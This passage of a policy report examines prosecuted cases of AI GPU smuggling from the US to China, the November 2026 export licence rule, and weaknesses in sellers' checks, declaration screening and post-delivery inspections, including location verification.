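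The employee removed the labels on 30 May and gave them to agents. A package containing hundreds of printed SANDKYAN labels reached the office from Hong Kong the same day. These labels were identical to those in the New Jersey warehouse, which connected the 85 GPUs to the earlier goods.

A carrier collected the GPUs on 2 June, and agents followed them to a different warehouse in New Jersey. The paperwork changed twice within four days.

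| Date and document | Shipper or address | Description | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June, bill of lading | Yuan's company | Not given in the affidavit | New Jersey warehouse |
| 3 June, labels and packing papers | First Colorado company's address | "Contactor controllers" | Company in Germany |
| 6 June, air-freight papers | Massachusetts GPU retailer | "Contactors controller" and "PCIE Modules" | Company in Taipei, via San Francisco |

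When agents visited on 3 June, the warehouse employees said they handled only imports, mostly from China, but a pallet there had export papers. The labels for contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) matched ones that the man from the Shenzhen company had already sent to the informant. The Colorado address also appeared on the Toronto declarations. The German company was also suspect, because an employee of the Shenzhen company had registered it at a German consulate in China with his Chinese passport. That employee was also the contact on the Toronto shipping documents.

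After the visit, someone replaced the German destination with Taipei and named the Massachusetts retailer as shipper. A Singapore company, which had bought the GPUs from that retailer, signed the end-user certifications. "PCIE modules" was a more plausible description, since PCIe is a standard way of connecting parts, including GPUs, inside a computer. Many such modules are not on the control list. But the same papers still described the goods as contactor controllers, which are electrical switches, and a shipment of those doesn't normally change country and shipper in three days.

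On 6 June, two days before the flight, BIS told the freight forwarder that it was detaining the shipment. On 10 June, agents opened all 26 boxes and found 85 A100s worth about $663,000, or $7,800 each.

Fox cites no document giving China as the destination of these GPUs. A genuine sale to Taiwan needed no licence, so the case for diversion rests on the Chinese and Hong Kong companies' control of the shipment and on the false descriptions, which cast doubt on Taiwan as the real destination.

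The group was still trying to save the shipment after the inspection. On 14 June, the man who had registered the German company told the others that BIS had asked the forwarder for documents and the forwarder had none. He had sent the forwarder two documents, including a "PCIE Module Catalogue".

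## What the cases show about weak points in the controls

The cases raise doubts about four safeguards: licences tied to a declared destination, sellers' checks on customers, the screening of export declarations, and inspections after delivery. A logistics company's representative helped agents find the New Jersey GPUs, and an employee at Yuan's firm led them to the 85 A100s. Without their help, both loads might well have left the country, since neither the licence rules nor the export declarations had stopped the earlier "adapter" shipments.

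### Two larger cases for comparison

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they had a Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

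Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His four counts include conspiracy to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). He must testify if prosecutors ask him to, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (EconoTimes). Sun's plea does not establish what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. In August the company denied that anyone now in its senior leadership had known about the scheme (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

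In the other case, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the San Gabriel Valley technology company, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million. An FBI official quoted by the Department of Justice says Lui sold them to the Chinese government, which is a more serious claim about the customer than any in the HSI cases.

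The FBI, BIS and the Justice Department's counterintelligence and export control section are credited in the Super Micro case, but HSI is not. In the Lui announcement, officials from three other agencies comment on the arrest, but nobody from HSI does.

### Declared destinations and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, whether a sale to Malaysia or Thailand needed a licence depended mainly on who the buyer was. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they still needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement therefore covered a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary but not an independent Malaysian company. To avoid it, a smuggler had to conceal the Chinese customer by naming another buyer. In the Los Angeles case that EconoTimes describes,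 shipments to Malaysia and Singapore left with paperwork that looked valid.

A licence rule alone can't stop smugglers who are determined to lie, and it would be unfair to judge the controls by that standard. But the rule does force them to lie in writing, which later helps prosecutors. The papers that described the 85 A100s as electrical switches, for example, are now part of Fox's evidence.

The new rule requires a licence for sales to five countries, whoever the buyer is, unless an exemption applies. Commerce released it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Public comments are open until 19 January 2027. Some goods already on their way have a 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster. The table applies the rule to shipments and orders in the HSI cases. It assumes that the exporter described the GPUs honestly and gave the first foreign stop as their final destination.

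| Shipment or order | Route | Licence needed under the new rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa, 400 A100s | Malaysia and Thailand | Yes |
| Houston, Hao Global's first shipment | Singapore, then Hong Kong | Yes |
| Georgia, 750 servers, never shipped | Thailand | Yes, for the 600 with a controlled chip |
| Houston, "adapters" | Canada | No |
| Houston, 85 A100s | Taiwan | No |

The rule could also have helped Lenovo. Hsu's answer that his second order was for a company in Thailand explained why the GPUs would leave the country without a licence. A seller who hears the same story today can ask to see the licence. BIS could also examine the Thai customer before anything shipped, as Nvidia did in the Georgia case.

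But every "yes" in the table depends on the exporter describing the goods honestly. An exporter who declares GPUs as adapters won't apply for a licence to send them to Malaysia, just as the Houston group didn't apply for one for Canada. Smugglers can also change routes. The first adapter declaration came only 16 days after BIS stopped Hsu's shipment in Atlanta, so a licence requirement for Malaysia may mostly shift smuggling to other routes.

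Taiwan is an obvious alternative. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with B300s, a newer Nvidia GPU, entered China. The Commerce Secretary can respond by adding countries to the list, and the Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

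The exemption for American buyers is another possible gap. An exporter needs no licence for the five countries if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets the reporting requirements. Yuan's company would not qualify, because its parent is in Beijing, but Janford, Hao Global and the two Colorado shell companies might have qualified on paper. A smuggler could claim that one of them was renting space in a Malaysian data centre and would run the GPUs there. The exporter would report the company's name to BIS, but someone at BIS would still have to notice that the company was a property business or had no bank account.

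Much of the rule is unrelated to smuggling, including a licence requirement for supplying GPUs to data centres anywhere that give companies headquartered in China remote access to large amounts of computing power. The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Such companies could previously rent GPUs abroad instead of importing them. If the rule removes that option, some may become more willing to pay smugglers, although the data centres could apply for licences.

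### Sellers' checks on their customers

Nvidia says its checks work. After the Tampa arrests, it described the export system as rigorous and said that even small resales of older products received strict scrutiny. It has also argued that smuggled GPUs make poor data centres, because it provides support only for authorised products. The Georgia case is Nvidia's best evidence that its checks work, since the company could not verify the Thai end user and the defendants got no hardware.

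The Tampa case doesn't fit that account well. The A100 is an older product, and Janford allegedly got 400 of them to China with a supplier's help. The lack of support also didn't deter buyers in the Houston case, who sent Hao Global more than $50 million.

Lenovo's checks also failed, because its compliance team accepted Hsu's two false answers about who would use the GPUs. Public records would probably have shown that Hao Global had done little business before its first order, although Lenovo may have seen forged material that the court documents do not describe. Lenovo was also selling domestically, so it had less reason to investigate than an exporter.

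In the Super Micro case, the alleged deception started inside the seller. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked with the buyer's executives to prepare false records so that Super Micro would approve the sales. A compliance team can ask an outsider for more documents and refuse the order if the answers are inconsistent, but it is in a much weaker position when a co-founder and board member wants the sale and allegedly helps falsify the records.

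Successful checks rarely become public, which is the main reason to be careful with this evidence. If a distributor turns away a suspicious customer, there is usually no crime to announce, and the Georgia case became known only because the defendants left incriminating messages. Many buyers, unlike Hao Global, may have given up after the first questionnaire. The cases can show that some sellers missed clear warning signs, but not how often sellers miss them.

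The fraud in the Georgia order had to get past both the seller and Nvidia, which suggests that a second check by a company with less to gain from the sale would make it harder for one dishonest distributor or executive to approve a fraudulent order. But this check would be slow and costly for small resales, and Nvidia may not know about hardware that changes hands several times.

Under the November rule, exporters should check whether people or companies in China own or control their customers. That may expose foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms, but a company like Hao Global, whose founder ran it from a Houston suburb, would probably pass. In these cases, the connection to China was mostly in the payments and in who gave the orders.

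Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive and the board, according to EconoTimes. Lawmakers were examining its business in China at the time, so the company could be responding to political pressure as much as to any fault it had found.

### Export declarations and the people who check them

The New York shipping company left the ECCN blank in its adapter declarations for two months, and Fox mentions no official who questioned the omission before agents spoke to the logistics company's representative. This doesn't establish that nobody read the declarations.

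The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. An affidavit written to establish probable cause doesn't have to list every question a customs officer asked, and officials may have chosen not to raise questions once they were watching the group. BIS had also stopped a shipment of Hsu's with incorrect shipping information in Atlanta that February. Investigators can also search declarations afterwards. The Toronto filings led agents to the Colorado company's empty address and to the contact in Shenzhen.

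Holding every shipment with a blank ECCN would stop too many ordinary goods, but checking for three signs together would narrow the search: a blank code, a freight building as the final destination, and a US company with no visible business. The first two were on the declarations, and a search of company records might have revealed the third. This screen would still stop some honest small exporters, and smugglers could avoid it by making up a code and a customer.

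Someone also has to follow up the results. Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before. That money has to cover export licensing and enforcement for all kinds of goods, and is less than a tenth of what the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly spent on servers. The new rule will add to the work because exporters to five more countries will send in licence applications and reports.

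More money will not help if managers discourage investigations, and insiders told CBS News that senior Commerce officials had done so. House Democrats have asked for records of the Megaspeed case, an inquiry into chip diversion in Singapore, to learn whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), describes the November rule as an attempt by Commerce to show that it was cracking down after such accounts. Oddly, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than to BIS.

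### Hardware after delivery

Once GPUs are abroad, companies and governments mostly learn where they are by asking the owner or visiting. The Super Micro case shows how smugglers can deceive visiting inspectors. In August 2025, the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the Southeast Asian buyer's storage sites. Prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. EconoTimes, citing the indictment, reports that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in the region.

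The US Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. The day before, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the dummies and their boxes. Prosecutors allege that Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

It's unclear whether the Commerce inspectors believed him. Prosecutors say only that the group was attempting to pass the inspection, and they announced charges three months later. The inspection may still have helped, because the group's preparations for it produced some of the best evidence in the case. But checking stickers and counting servers cannot show that a server works, let alone that it is the one the company sold. Inspectors could turn on a random sample of servers and read the serial numbers stored in the GPUs, which would be much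 harder to fake than stickers.

Location verification would do something similar from a distance. A trusted server sends a GPU a message, and the GPU returns an answer signed with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the time the answer takes sets a limit on how far away the GPU can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

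If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a GPU within 10 milliseconds, the GPU is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A dummy server could not answer at all. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner without copying the key.

The method is less useful for Taiwan because Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, is only about 250 kilometres from Taipei. A signal can make the round trip in 2.5 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays can hide a difference that small. The GPU also has to be switched on and connected to the internet. An owner in China can keep it offline, so the method works only if someone treats a failure to respond as a reason to investigate. GPUs in storage wouldn't respond either, and many A100s and H100s already abroad may lack the necessary software.

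Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips. Supporters see it as a way to keep checking after the sale, when a false end-user certificate would already have been accepted. Nvidia has objected to building in anything that lets outsiders control or disable its chips, although a location check does not require a remote off switch. In December 2025 the company said it was developing location software that customers could choose to install. That would help an honest data-centre operator find missing GPUs, but a smuggler would not install it. None of the main changes Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule makes location verification compulsory.

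### How much smuggling the cases miss

Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators found and could prove. The Houston group hired outside crews, used someone else's warehouses and discussed its plans in group chats, which gave agents witnesses and messages. A buyer with a real data centre, an ordinary order and fewer helpers would be harder to catch. The known cases may therefore make smugglers look clumsier than they usually are.

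For the same reason, the number of cases is weak evidence of whether smuggling is growing. Prosecutors announced more cases, and larger ones, in 2026, but that could reflect more smuggling, more investigators or simply the time it takes to build a case. The hardware in the Super Micro case, for example, had moved in 2024 and 2025.

Little of the smuggling can be observed directly, so estimates of the total have to rely on indirect evidence and are imprecise. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, based partly on press reports about smugglers and chips on sale in China. They put the number of AI chips smuggled into the country in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000.

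The Super Micro charges, which came later, allow a rough comparison. At the price Hao Global agreed to pay, just under $23,000 per GPU, $2.5 billion would buy about 110,000 GPUs. The real number was probably lower, because a server's price includes other parts and some of the servers may have held newer, more expensive GPUs. The purchases were also spread over two years, and prosecutors do not say that every server reached China. Even so, one buyer may have acquired tens of thousands of GPUs. If much of that hardware was diverted in 2024, the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range is too low.

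One undetected scheme on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case would be many times larger than the Tampa and Houston cases combined. The uncertainty also makes the November rule hard to evaluate, because smuggling could fall by half and still be within the estimated range.
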